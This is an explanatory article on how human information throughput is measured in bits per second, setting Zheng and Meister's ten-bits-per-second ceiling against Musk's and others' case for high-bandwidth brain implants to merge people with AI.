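# Human information throughput and the bandwidth argument for merging with AI

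## How information rates are measured in people and in brain implants

Human information throughput is the speed, in bits per second, at which people turn what they perceive and think into choices. It is at the center of a dispute over whether people should join their brains to AI systems. Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks humans and machines may become one, as Vance reports in *The Merge*. Musk argues that fingers are too slow a link to a computer and that a fast connection to the brain would solve the problem. Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, hold that the brain itself is the slow part. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts human throughput at about ten bits per second and predicts that Musk would communicate at about that rate with his implant.

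Musk makes the bandwidth argument, and the neuroscientists reply with the ceiling argument. Both concern a merger, in which a brain and an AI are coupled so closely that they work as one system. Both also rely on figures in bits per second, which can measure very different things. For example, an implant may record 200 million bits of data in the time its user takes to convey eight bits by making choices.

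### Reading from the brain and sending to it

A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the nervous system, sends signals into it, or does both. In the implants discussed here, electrodes pick up the small voltages of active nerve cells, and a program called a decoder works out from them what the person is trying to do. The hospital group Mass General Brigham describes a typing implant in *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*. Two participants, one with the nerve disease ALS and one with a spinal cord injury, attempted finger movements. The electrodes sensed the accompanying brain activity, a computer translated it into letters, and a language model (a program that predicts likely text) refined the result.

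Sending works the other way round. Electrodes pass current into nerve cells and make them fire. Zheng and Meister give the example of implants for certain kinds of blindness, in which a video camera supplies the signals and electrodes in the eye stimulate the cells whose fibers form the optic nerve. Neuralink's current implant, the N1, only reads. Data travel from the brain to the computer and not back, according to a fan site's explainer, ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*

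### Bits and entropy

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely outcomes occurred, such as how a fair coin landed. Seeing the roll of a fair eight-sided die gives three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are always enough to identify the number. Asking whether it is above four leaves four possibilities, the next question leaves two, and the last leaves one. In general, learning which of N equally likely outcomes occurred gives log₂ N bits, which is the number of times N must be halved to reach 1.

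Outcomes are seldom equally likely, however. Suppose a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten. Anyone who bets on heads will usually be right before looking, so the toss tells them less on average. Entropy is the measure of this average uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of an outcome, and Σ means the sum over all outcomes. The term −log₂ p is large for a rare outcome and zero for a certain one, and multiplying it by p and adding gives the average. The fair coin gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 1, or 1 bit. The die gives eight terms of ⅛ × 3, or 3 bits. For the bent coin, heads contributes about 0.14 and tails about 0.33, which makes 0.47 bits.

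Letters in English text are partly predictable, which reduces the information each one carries. After a q, for example, the next letter is nearly always u, so typing the u adds almost no information. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every point, each would carry 4.7 bits. Zheng and Meister instead use an estimate of roughly one bit per character from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The choice makes a large difference to any claim about speed. For the same text, the rate of a device that typed two letters per second would be 9.4 bits per second using the first figure and about 2 using the second.

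### Why a rate needs a task

Zheng and Meister explain why a person's throughput can't be measured by watching them for a long time, sorting what they do in each second into distinct actions, and computing the entropy of the result. The answer depends on how finely the observer measures. If someone scratches a toe, a record in microns distinguishes far more versions of the movement than a record in centimeters, so the entropy is higher. The same is true of typing. Suppose a typist's keystrokes vary in length over a range of 64 milliseconds, with every length equally likely. Timing them to the millisecond adds six bits per keystroke, and each doubling of the clock's precision adds another bit, even though the typing is the same.

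Giving the person a task determines which differences between actions count. If the task is to copy a manuscript, striking a different key changes the text, so it is a different action. Holding the key down for 91 milliseconds instead of 92 changes nothing in the text, and the typist almost certainly did not intend it, so the two count as the same action. Differences that bear on the task are signal and the rest are noise, including how hard the typist strikes the key. For a pianist, how hard and how long a key is pressed would be signal, because both are part of the music. For some activities, nobody knows how to separate signal from noise. Zheng and Meister leave out dancing and dreaming, for which they think throughput would be hard even to define.

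A task also supplies something to check the actions against. Someone who bangs on eight keys at random produces plenty of entropy and conveys nothing. The quantity that captures the difference is mutual information, the total entropy of the actions minus the entropy that remains once the observer knows the task and its context:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

A stands for the possible actions, C for the context, and the vertical bar means "given". Imagine a panel with eight lamps and a key under each. The lamps light up equally often, and the person must press the key under the lit one. The presses then have an entropy of 3 bits. If the person never makes a mistake, anyone who sees the lamp can predict the key, the second term is zero, and every press carries the full 3 bits. If one press in ten is wrong, with the mistakes spread evenly over the other seven keys, about 0.75 bits of uncertainty remain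 and each press carries 2.25. For the person banging at random, knowing the lamp is no help at all, and the result is 3 − 3 = 0. (In running text the first term must also allow for the letters already typed, or the u after the q would count as a full choice.)

Dividing the bits per press by the time per press gives a rate. At two presses per second, the person who makes no errors on the lamp panel achieves 6 bits per second, and the one who errs a tenth of the time achieves 4.5. This behavioral rate measures how much a person's choices determine the outcome of a task, in bits per second, and excludes irrelevant variation.

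A single behavioral test doesn't establish the limit of a person's information rate. In Shannon's theory, every channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information (Lappin and Bell, 2021, *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*). An undemanding test will measure a rate well below that capacity. Zheng and Meister imagine a typist copying a manuscript that consists of one letter repeated endlessly. However skilled she is, she can convey very little, because the manuscript contains almost no information. Measuring capacity requires varied material, good working conditions and a practiced person with a reason to hurry, so the evidence includes professional typists and competitive video-game players. Many of the numbers are still rough. Zheng and Meister think their less exact estimates are probably right to within a factor of two in either direction. That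 error is tolerable when the question is whether a link could make people thousands of times faster, but much less so when it is whether one implant is 20% faster than another.

### Choices, experience and computation

These rates count choices, not the richness of a person's experience or the amount of computation in the brain. Accepting a marriage proposal and accepting sugar in tea each settle one bit if yes and no were equally likely. A chess player who picks one of 32 equally likely moves settles five bits. If the move takes five seconds, the rate is one bit per second. If it takes ten minutes, the rate is below a hundredth of a bit per second, even though the player has probably thought harder.

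Lappin and Bell call Shannon's measure weak because it treats two signals as either the same or different, ignoring their similarity, their order and the distance between them. For example, often pressing a key next to the right one can reduce the measured information by exactly as many bits as often pressing one at the far end of the panel. They consider this a serious shortcoming for describing what people see, such as the moving landscape a pilot uses to judge a landing. They still use bits per second to measure how fast people recognize a visual change and respond, since an experimenter can time and count responses even when nobody can list everything that was there to see.

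A person's behavioral rate can be low even when their brain is very active. The biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang illustrates this with a Rubik's cube in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026). Each turn involves placing the fingers, steadying the grip, coordinating muscles and correcting by touch. Jiang observes that none of this adds to the behavioral rate, because it all serves one decision about which face to turn.

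Jiang also identifies a gap in the ceiling argument. The existing estimates come from people acting through ordinary bodies and tools, so a faster stream of plans or meanings could in principle run behind the behavior. Jiang considers the size of any such stream a question for experiment. Both sides would expect people to type slowly, so slow typing doesn't favor either one. To favor the ceiling argument, the evidence has to show that the rate stays low when the fingers and voice are bypassed.

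### Three rates in one implant

The N1 records data about 200 times faster than it can transmit it. It has more than 1,000 electrodes on threads finer than a human hair, according to *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*, from a London hospital's research center. When Neuralink invited engineers to find a way to compress the recordings, it specified 1,024 electrodes, each sampled 20,000 times per second at 10 bits per sample. That comes to about 205 million bits per second. Neuralink sought compression because the implant can send only about 1 million bits per second by radio.

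Both numbers describe interface capacity, the amount of raw data per second that a device can record from the brain or deliver to it. Bits here are units of storage. A ten-bit voltage reading takes up ten binary digits whether it records a nerve cell firing or electrical noise, and whether or not the cell's activity is related to what the person wants.

Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient of Neuralink's N1 implant, is paralyzed and moves a cursor by thought. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that he reached 8.0 bits per second in a test that required him to select targets on a grid. A trial participant has since reached 11.32. The score reflects how quickly and accurately the user picks targets, not how fast the pointer travels, as Antipov notes in *Рекорд мозга* (2026). On a grid of 256 equally likely squares, one correct click per second would earn 8 bits per second.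 The N1's raw recording capacity is about 25 million times Arbaugh's score. ElonX reports that only about 15 percent of his electrodes were active, and counting only those lowers the ratio to almost four million.

The extra data may still be useful. The brain activity that matters for a task is noisy and scattered, and Jiang argues that reliably recovering a slow signal from it may require recordings with vastly more raw bandwidth than the signal. More electrodes can make a decoder more accurate without increasing how much the user has to communicate.

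Arbaugh's 8.0 bits per second is a decoded rate, which measures the information in the correct selections, letters or words that a device recovers from recorded brain activity. In his test it is also a behavioral rate, because his selections determined the result. The two rates can differ. A poor decoder loses choices the user has made, so the decoded rate drops below what the same person could achieve with a working hand. A very good decoder may pick up things the user never chose to express, such as the words Jiang mentions that are active in the brain's language system while they are still only candidates for what the person will say. Such a word may help with prediction, but it becomes the person's own message only when they select and confirm it.

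The clearest case of a decoded rate that involves no choice comes from sheep. Paradromics (2026), a company that makes brain implants, recorded 421 channels of brain activity while playing tones of different pitches. A small neural network then predicted the pitch from the activity between 10 and 60 milliseconds after each tone began. It recovered 204 bits per second from one animal and 232 from another. In *Think Fast*, the company described its result of over 200 bits per second as more than 20 times faster than the performance first reported for implants such as Neuralink's. This compares the rate at which sounds could be decoded from a sheep's brain with the rate at which a man picked targets on a screen. The sheep experiment is an informative test of how much the hardware can pick up, but it gives no behavioral rate because the sheep had nothing to decide.

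## Musk's proposal: a faster link so that humans keep up with AI

Musk set out the bandwidth argument at length in an August 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Elon Musk*, Lex Fridman Podcast). He says Neuralink's long-term aspiration is to improve "AI human symbiosis" by increasing the bandwidth between AI and humans. He thinks even a benign AI would get bored waiting for a person to produce a few words. For the AI, he says, it would be "like talking to a tree" if it can communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second and the person at bits per second.

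Musk thinks people are already partway to a merger with AI, because their phones, laptops and apps act as a third layer of the mind. In his account, the first layer is the limbic system, which he calls primitive and which supplies wants such as food and sex. The second is the cortex, which thinks and plans. Although the cortex is much smarter, it spends most of its effort keeping the limbic system happy. The third layer serves the other two. This is a simplified picture of the brain, but Musk draws on it when Fridman asks what use humans would be to a superintelligent species. He answers that humans might be a source of "will", and that a benign AI could work to satisfy human wants much as the cortex works to satisfy the limbic system.

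Musk thinks the problem is that too little information gets through between layers or between people. A speaker has to model the listener's mind, compress a concept into a few syllables, and hope that the listener reconstructs something similar. He calls the process very lossy and thinks it takes up much of the brain's computation. He asks Fridman to imagine communicating clearly at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the normal speed.

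Musk didn't present this as a formal argument, but it can be rewritten as four premises:

1. AI systems communicate far faster than people do.
2. People think faster than they can speak or type, so much of their thought goes unexpressed.
3. A device in the brain can carry the surplus.
4. Carrying the surplus will keep people useful to AI systems, or in control of them.

### Machine speed and human speed

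The first premise is true of the links between computers. Musk repeated it to China's state broadcaster in September 2026. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) that he put the human peak at about 100 bits per second and the rate between computers at trillions.

However, a terabit per second measures raw data moving between machines, while the human number is closer to a behavioral rate. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of output for humans and AI. An AI that wrote 100 words per second, at five to nine bits per word, would produce 500 to 900 bits per second. That is far faster than anyone talks, but more than a billion times slower than a terabit link. Even a thousand copies writing at once would together produce less than a megabit (a million bits) per second.

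Taken literally, the comparison with a tree also counts against Musk's remedy, because an AI that got bored waiting for an unaided human would presumably also get bored waiting for one with an implant. A message that takes one second over a terabit link would take about 3,200 years at ten bits per second and eleven and a half days with a megabit implant.

Musk also told Fridman that people average less than one bit per second over a whole day. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day. Tokens are the units of text that a language model handles, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. He mistakenly counted each token as one bit. At Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character, an ordinary English word carries five or six bits, and a less predictable word carries more.

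A person who averages one bit per second over 24 hours produces 86,400 bits, which is 17,280 words at five bits per word or 9,600 words at nine. Someone who says 15,000 words in a day, which takes 100 minutes at 150 words per minute, averages between 0.87 and 1.56 bits per second. Someone who says only 5,000 words averages between 0.29 and 0.52. Although Musk's method is wrong, his answer is about right for a moderately talkative person and clearly right for a quiet one.

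The daily average is low mainly because people spend most of the day not talking. During the 100 minutes spent talking, the same speaker conveys between 12.5 and 22.5 bits per second. A link 1,000 times faster than speech could deliver the day's 15,000 words in six seconds, but the daily average would rise only if the person had more to say.

Musk's more recent figure of 100 bits per second looks too high for speech. To reach it, a person would have to say about 11 words per second if each word carried nine bits, or 20 if each carried five.

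### Whether people have more to convey

The ceiling argument denies the second premise. If Zheng and Meister are right in predicting that Musk would still communicate at about ten bits per second with an implant, there is little surplus for the implant to carry.

Musk's case for a surplus rests mostly on everyday experience. People often feel that they have an idea before they have the words for it. He also points out that he usually plays podcasts at one and a half times normal speed, and at double speed when he is paying attention. This suggests that listeners have capacity to spare. It is weaker evidence about speakers, because the software speeds up the recording after someone has thought of the words at the ordinary pace. The speedup is also only a factor of two, while Musk is hoping for a factor of 1,000. Fridman wasn't sure he would understand speech at ten times the normal speed.

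Musk's remarks about memes suggest an alternative to a faster link. He says that one well-chosen word can replace ten simple ones, and that a meme conveys a whole structure of ideas because the listener already has the template. In Shannon's terms, if two friends share 1,024 equally likely memes, sending one conveys ten bits, however rich the idea is, because the listener already knows what each meme means. This is a good reason to think a slow link can accomplish a lot between partners who know each other well. An AI with information about its user's habits and projects could work from short instructions in the same way, without an implant.

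Musk also concedes that compressing a thought may be good for people, because it forces them to find what matters most in it. With a higher data rate, he thinks it "highly probable" that communication would become "far more verbose". His first computer had 8 kilobytes of memory, so he thought about every byte, whereas an iPhone app that only displays "Hello world" now takes up several megabytes. Three megabytes is 24 million bits, for a message that carries about 11 bits at Shannon's rate. Musk still prefers the computer with more memory, as would most people. But if an implant's extra capacity went to padding of this kind, it would transmit more data without raising the behavioral rate, because the user's choices would convey no more information than before.

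### The megabit forecast

For the third premise, Musk cited Neuralink's results with its first patient, Arbaugh. According to the transcript, he said that Arbaugh achieved "a bit per second" with only 10 to 15 percent of the electrodes working, and that this was twice the world record. He almost certainly said "eight bits per second". Neuralink reported 8.0 for Arbaugh, "eight" and "a" sound alike, and the transcript carries a warning that it may contain errors. Eight also fits the claim about the record better, because it implies a previous record of about four bits per second. A figure of one would mean that the best earlier implant let its user make only one yes-or-no choice every two seconds.

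From there Musk expected to pass the record by orders of magnitude, reaching 100 bits per second and then 1,000. He said that "maybe" in five years, which would be August 2029, "we might be at a megabit" per second, faster than anyone could type or speak. This was a loose forecast made in conversation, but it is specific enough to check.

Progress so far has been nowhere near fast enough. The best result by a Neuralink trial participant, 11.32 bits per second, is about half a doubling above Arbaugh's 8.0. Reaching a megabit per second from there would take more than 16 further doublings, or about one every two months over the 32 months from December 2026 to August 2029. According to *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, Musk acknowledged in the September 2026 interview that current devices are still very far from the high-bandwidth link he has in mind, and that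 the work at this stage is mostly to show that the technology is feasible.

More electrodes would probably not close the gap. Neuralink plans more than 3,000 channels by 2026, 10,000 by 2027 and 25,000 by 2028, according to *2026 Annual Report* by McGill, a self-published writer. These figures need more caution than those in a company document would. If Neuralink kept to that schedule and the decoded rate rose in proportion to the number of channels, which is a generous assumption, going from 1,024 channels to 25,000 would raise the rate from 11.32 bits per second to about 276. That would meet the first of Musk's targets but fall short of the megabit per second by a factor of more than 3,000.

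Neuralink already has a megabit link in terms of interface capacity, since the N1's radio sends about a million bits of data per second. Musk, however, was forecasting how fast a person would communicate, since he put his megabit in the same series as Arbaugh's score and compared it with typing and speaking.

In October 2025 he also made a forecast that looks easier to meet. According to the investment research firm Sacra, he said it "won't be long" before implant users can beat most people at video games that reward fast reactions. Bypassing the nerves and muscles of the arm could shorten the delay between deciding and acting. A player who fires a tenth of a second sooner will win more duels, but each shot still reflects only one decision. Success at such games would therefore be weak evidence for the bandwidth argument unless the players were also making more decisions per second.

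### Staying useful or in control

Musk's own predictions seem to conflict with the fourth premise. In July 2026 he said in an interview that he expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to lose control in ten (The Economist, *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). If the megabit implant arrived on schedule in 2029, people would have had it for about seven years when they lost control. Perhaps Musk expects few people to have implants by then, or no longer thinks a fast link would be enough.

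It is also doubtful that a faster link would keep people useful. Musk thinks AI systems and robots will eventually do most digital and physical jobs and make human work "optional", as reported in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. A faster link would not make workers necessary in such an economy. People's remaining role would be to supply the will, and it isn't obvious that this needs much bandwidth. In Musk's own account, the limbic system's fairly simple wants direct a much smarter cortex. Whether supplying wants amounts to control depends on how people direct AI systems in practice.

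Musk made a more modest claim for the fast link in the 2026 interview. He said any technology that speeds up human communication will improve alignment between people and machines, meaning that AI systems do what people want. This is plausible when someone knows what they want and lacks only the time to explain it. But a faster link does almost nothing for a person who needs an hour to decide whether an AI's plan is acceptable, because the answer they send may be a single bit.

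Other writers accept the fourth premise without Musk's numbers. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that humans will struggle to keep a collective grasp on the world without several technological breakthroughs besides general AI, including the "accelerated fusion of man and machine". An argument like this doesn't depend on Musk's megabit figure, but it does need to explain what the fusion would let people do that they can't do with a screen.

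### The aims of Neuralink, Altman and Merge Labs

In 2019, before the current AI boom, Musk described a "scalable high-bandwidth brain-machine interface system" that would give people "the option of merging with AI", according to R&D World. He told Fridman that Neuralink would first spend several years repairing neurological damage, and that its second product, Blindsight, is meant to give sight to blind people by stimulating the visual cortex. He would consider implants for healthy people once thousands of patients had used them for years with minimal risk. For paralyzed patients, he wants to "give people superpowers" from the start by exceeding ordinary human speed rather than only restoring it.

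The medical case for an implant is much stronger than the case for healthy users, because patients have much worse alternatives. Vance reports that before his implant, Arbaugh used his computer with a stick held in his mouth. A healthy user has two working hands and a voice, and an implant would have to work enough better than those to justify brain surgery.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil also makes a version of the bandwidth argument. In September 2026 he joined Subsense, a company developing a brain-computer interface based on nanoparticles. He wants to merge the smartphone with the brain, and he said that external devices slow people's access to AI, according to Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

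Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued for a merger as a way to avoid conflict. His essay *The Merge* (2017) doesn't mention communication speed. He argues that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it would be better to have "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and thinks it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had already begun, because phones, social media feeds and search engines were shaping what people did, felt and thought.

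The ceiling argument has little force against this version, since people can be on the same team as something that communicates much faster than they do. But Altman still needs a reason to expect that merging will bring the two sides' interests together. As evidence that the merge has begun, he points to the influence algorithms have gained over people, and he writes that he became extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. Those algorithms served goals their creators had set. Close coupling had not put them on the user's team, and a closer connection could give a badly directed algorithm even more influence. In 2025 Altman still expected a gradual process, writing that "the merge happens slowly", as quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

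Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs to build the hardware. The company has raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game executive Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Its stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) promises interfaces with "much higher bandwidth" but gives no figure in bits per second. It also says the interfaces will benefit from AI that can interpret a person's intent from "limited and noisy signals". Such AI would help even if the bandwidth stayed low.

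Merge Labs hopes to increase interface capacity. Electrodes pick up only nearby cells, and today's most aggressive implants go a few millimeters into the brain. Ultrasound can travel many centimeters through tissue and, according to co-founder Sumner Norman, still resolve details of a hundred microns. The founders plan to put proteins into nerve cells to make the cells' activity easier for ultrasound to detect. They have not said how they would deliver the proteins; Core Memory presumes a gene therapy, and notes that no current one could spread widely enough through the brain. An early device might sit on the membrane that covers the brain, and a later one outside the head. Like Neuralink, Merge Labs will begin with patients and hopes eventually to reach the general public.

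Another co-founder, Alex Blania, thinks people will need a way to use very capable AI to become more imaginative and creative and to understand things better, which has little to do with keeping pace. He considers such a device as important as human-level AI itself. He and his colleagues consulted scientists across the field and concluded that "nothing right now is actually on the path" to what they want. They are judging competitors, including Neuralink, but their conclusion agrees with Musk's own admission about current devices. Blania expects the work to take many years and says that a lot of scientific risk remains.

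Altman has said he "would definitely not sew something to my brain", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*. He would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and suggested that a "read-only" device might be enough for him. With such a device, he would still have to read or listen to the reply.

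## Typing, speaking and memorizing: how the ten-bit estimate was made

Zheng and Meister based the ceiling argument on measurements from earlier studies, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. They ran no new experiments for their article, which appeared in the journal *Neuron* on December 17, 2024 (Isaacs-Thomas, 2025). Zheng told Caltech Magazine that she hadn't believed brains could be slower than the internet, but she went through about a century of published examples and kept arriving at roughly ten bits per second.

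The survey opens with the game Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A well-chosen question yields one bit, so twenty of them can single out one thing among 2²⁰, or about a million. If the guesser wins routinely, the thinker must have been choosing from about a million possibilities. The choice took a few seconds, which suggests a rate of ten bits per second or less. The estimate is loose because nobody timed the thinker, but the other cases in the survey have clearer timings.

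### The typist and the entropy of English

An advanced typist copies 120 words per minute. Zheng and Meister count five characters per word and use Shannon's estimate of one bit per character:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Meister explains the result another way in The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*. He says the typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is about ten bits because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. There are about 141 trillion possible strings of ten letters, but almost all are gibberish that no manuscript would contain.

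The figure of one bit per character is harder to establish than a typist's speed or the number of letters in a word. According to Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a passage from the letters before it, and used their results to estimate the entropy at 0.6 to 1.0 bits per letter. At the typist's speed, that range gives 6 to 10 bits per second.

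Researchers can now run the same guessing game with language models. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, had a model predict 925 short stories token by token and measured how unexpected each token was. The average was 3.7 bits per token. At three to four characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate. They also found that children's stories are more predictable than ordinary fiction and that poetry is less predictable. A typist who copies a poem therefore has a higher information rate than one who copies a children's story at the same speed.

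The estimate also depends on how much of the text the guesser has already seen. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), Scheibner, Smith and Bialek report that their models' uncertainty was within Shannon's bounds after 100 characters of context and kept falling as the context grew. On ordinary web text, it was still falling at about 10,000 characters. Lufkin and colleagues tested books and scientific documents and found no plateau over twelve doublings of the context. An older conjecture holds that the entropy per letter eventually approaches zero. If it does, a reader with a long enough memory would learn almost nothing from each new letter of a very long book, however fast someone typed it.

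So the entropy of English depends on the reader. One bit per character is still a sensible choice for typists, because Shannon got it from people guessing text, and typists predict text roughly as those people did.

Zheng and Meister point out that expert typists rely on the predictability of English, and slow down sharply when they copy random characters, even though they press the same keys. A random letter carries 4.7 bits, so a typist with a fixed limit of ten bits per second would slow from ten letters per second to about two. The slowdown is consistent with such a limit, but it could also reflect practice, since typists have typed "the" and "-ing" many thousands of times and have never practiced sequences like "qzv".

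### Taking movement away

If slow fingers were the main limit, people should do much better at a task that barely uses them. Zheng and Meister's example is blindfolded speedcubing, in which the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. In 2023 Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds, of which he spent about 5.5 studying the cube. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so he had to take in about 65 bits to identify his. (The survey's preprint misprints the count as 4.3 × 10¹⁶, but its figure of 65 bits is correct.) Over 5.5 seconds, that is about 11.8 bits per second.

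Cherry turned the cube and moved his eyes while studying it, but much more slowly than he moved when solving it, and his information rate was still close to the typist's. Zheng and Meister add that blindfolded cubers spend about as long studying the cube as solving it, and that solving should take much longer if movement were a serious limit. This second point is weaker because the length of the solving phase depends on how many turns the competitor's method needs, which has little to do with the 65 bits.

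Perhaps Cherry could see the arrangement quickly and needed most of the 5.5 seconds to memorize it. Zheng and Meister find it hard to imagine a perception test that doesn't require people to remember something for at least a few seconds. Since they can't shorten the memory interval, they look at what happens when it is much longer.

In the memory sport of speed cards, competitors study a shuffled deck for as long as they choose and then recall its order. Recall begins five minutes after they first see the deck. A deck has 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶. The record holder in 2018 studied for 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. In another event, competitors study pages of ones and zeros for five minutes and then have fifteen minutes to reproduce them. The record is 1,467 correct digits, or 4.9 bits per second of study.

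The cube solver had to remember what he saw for about ten seconds, and the card memorizer for 300. The card memorizer still had the higher rate, which suggests that the need to retain information was not what kept the rates low.

The three events also differ in length, since competitors study the cards for 13 seconds but must sustain their effort for five minutes in the binary event. Competitors typically imagine walking through a familiar place and putting each item somewhere along the route, which presumably takes extra time. The results are good evidence that fingers aren't the main limit, but weaker evidence about whether memory is, because all three competitors had to memorize something. A person who sends commands through an implant may not have to memorize anything.

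### Reactions, aiming and games

In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick tested people on a task with almost nothing to remember. They watched two to ten lamps light up in random order and pressed the matching key each time. Their response time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment in 1953, measured the choices in bits and found that response time rose linearly with the number of bits. The rate was about 5 bits per second, so each extra bit added about 200 milliseconds. Doubling the number of lamps adds one bit, so going from two lamps to four adds as much time as going from four to eight.

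A more recent experiment found a much smaller delay per bit. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), Lynn, Papadopoulos and colleagues showed people five squares on a screen, with one or two highlighted, and had them press the corresponding keys. A hidden pattern determined which combinations could follow which. Each extra bit of uncertainty about the next combination added only 32 milliseconds to people's reaction time, which looks like a rate of 31 bits per second.

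But this counts only the part of the reaction time that grows with the information. Every reaction also includes a fixed delay for seeing the squares and moving the fingers. If the fixed delay were half a second, a two-bit choice would take 0.564 seconds, and actual throughput would be about 3.5 bits per second. Lynn and colleagues also relied on people learning the hidden pattern, and they estimate that 21 percent of participants had completely disordered expectations. Someone who doesn't know which combinations are likely can't respond faster to them, so poor learning probably lowered the measured time per bit. An implant might shorten the fixed delay, because signals would no longer have to travel to the hand.

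In 1954, Paul Fitts measured aiming by having participants move their forearms rapidly back and forth between targets. He calculated the bits in each movement as the base-2 logarithm of twice the distance to the target divided by its width. For a target 2 centimeters wide and 16 centimeters away, this is log₂(32/2), or 4 bits. Someone who makes such a movement every 0.4 seconds achieves 10 bits per second. Well-practiced participants reached 10 to 12 bits per second in all four of his tasks, in bursts of up to 20 seconds.

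Zheng and Meister include video games partly for readers too young to know typewriters. Professional players of the strategy game StarCraft reach 1,000 actions per minute in intense battles. Many of those actions repeat an order the player has already given, so Zheng and Meister consider one bit per action a generous estimate. It gives a peak of 16.7 bits per second, although their table lists 10.

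Zheng and Meister's figure for Tetris, in which players rotate and place falling pieces, appears to contain an arithmetic error. They allow four orientations and nine positions for a piece, so each placement conveys at most log₂ 36, or 5.2 bits. The best players place three to four pieces per second, which gives 16 to 21 bits per second. The paper's figure is about 7, which is what you get if you multiply 36 by the number of pieces per second before taking the logarithm. The higher figure is an upper limit because it treats every placement as equally likely, and a good player would never consider most of them.

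The table lists the twelve rates in the survey as Zheng and Meister give them.

| Task | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Reacting to lamps | Hick's and Hyman's reaction times | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris | 36 placements, 3 to 4 pieces per second | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 keystrokes per second, 1 bit each | 10 |
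| Playing StarCraft | up to 1,000 actions per minute | 10 |
| Aiming at targets | Fitts's best results | 10 to 12 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words per minute | about 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 7 to 9 letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | syllables per second × bits per syllable | 39 |
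| Recognizing objects | about two objects in half a second | 30 to 50 |

The last three rates are well above ten, and each depends on a debatable step. The reading estimate assumes that the eyes take in seven to nine letters at every stop and lose no time moving between stops. Zheng and Meister write that speed readers can triple their rate to as much as 700 words per minute, which implies an ordinary rate of about 233 words per minute, or 19 bits per second. By either estimate, reading is faster than typing, which matters for devices that send information into the brain.

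The estimate for recognizing objects comes from a 1956 experiment in which fifty people saw 16 line drawings at once for half a second. All of them recognized at least one object, most recognized two, and one person named three. If the objects came from a vocabulary of 1,000 nouns, each name carries about 10 bits, and two names carry about 20. Zheng and Meister divide 20 bits by the half second of viewing time and get 40 bits per second. But the viewers could keep thinking after the drawings disappeared, and they still had to find the names. If the whole process took two seconds, the rate would be 10 bits per second. Choosing an object in Twenty Questions also involves 20 bits, but Zheng and Meister allow a few seconds for that choice and so get a rate of ten bits per second or less.

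### Four estimates for speech

Estimates for speech differ by a factor of three. Zheng and Meister start from 160 words per minute, which designers of instructional presentations recommend so that audiences can follow comfortably. At five bits per word, this gives 13 bits per second, though speakers can go faster.

In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured 17 languages, counting syllables rather than words, and reported a rate of 39 bits per second. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research organization CNRS, gives a range of five to eight bits per syllable. People speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, so the information rate is nearly the same across languages. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on how the brain assembles speech sounds, reports an average pace of around six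 syllables per second. At 39 bits per second, that implies about 6.5 bits per syllable.

Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, measured English audiobooks and got results in between. A small language model with 20 million parameters gave 28 bits per second, and a larger one with 3 billion, still small by current standards, gave about 25. Kamper's main collection contains 9.4 million words in 960 hours, or 163 words per minute. This is almost exactly Zheng and Meister's pace, so the difference in their results must come from the bits per word. If the recordings Kamper used for testing had the same pace, each word carried 10.3 bits under the small model and 9.3 under the larger one, compared with Zheng and Meister's five.

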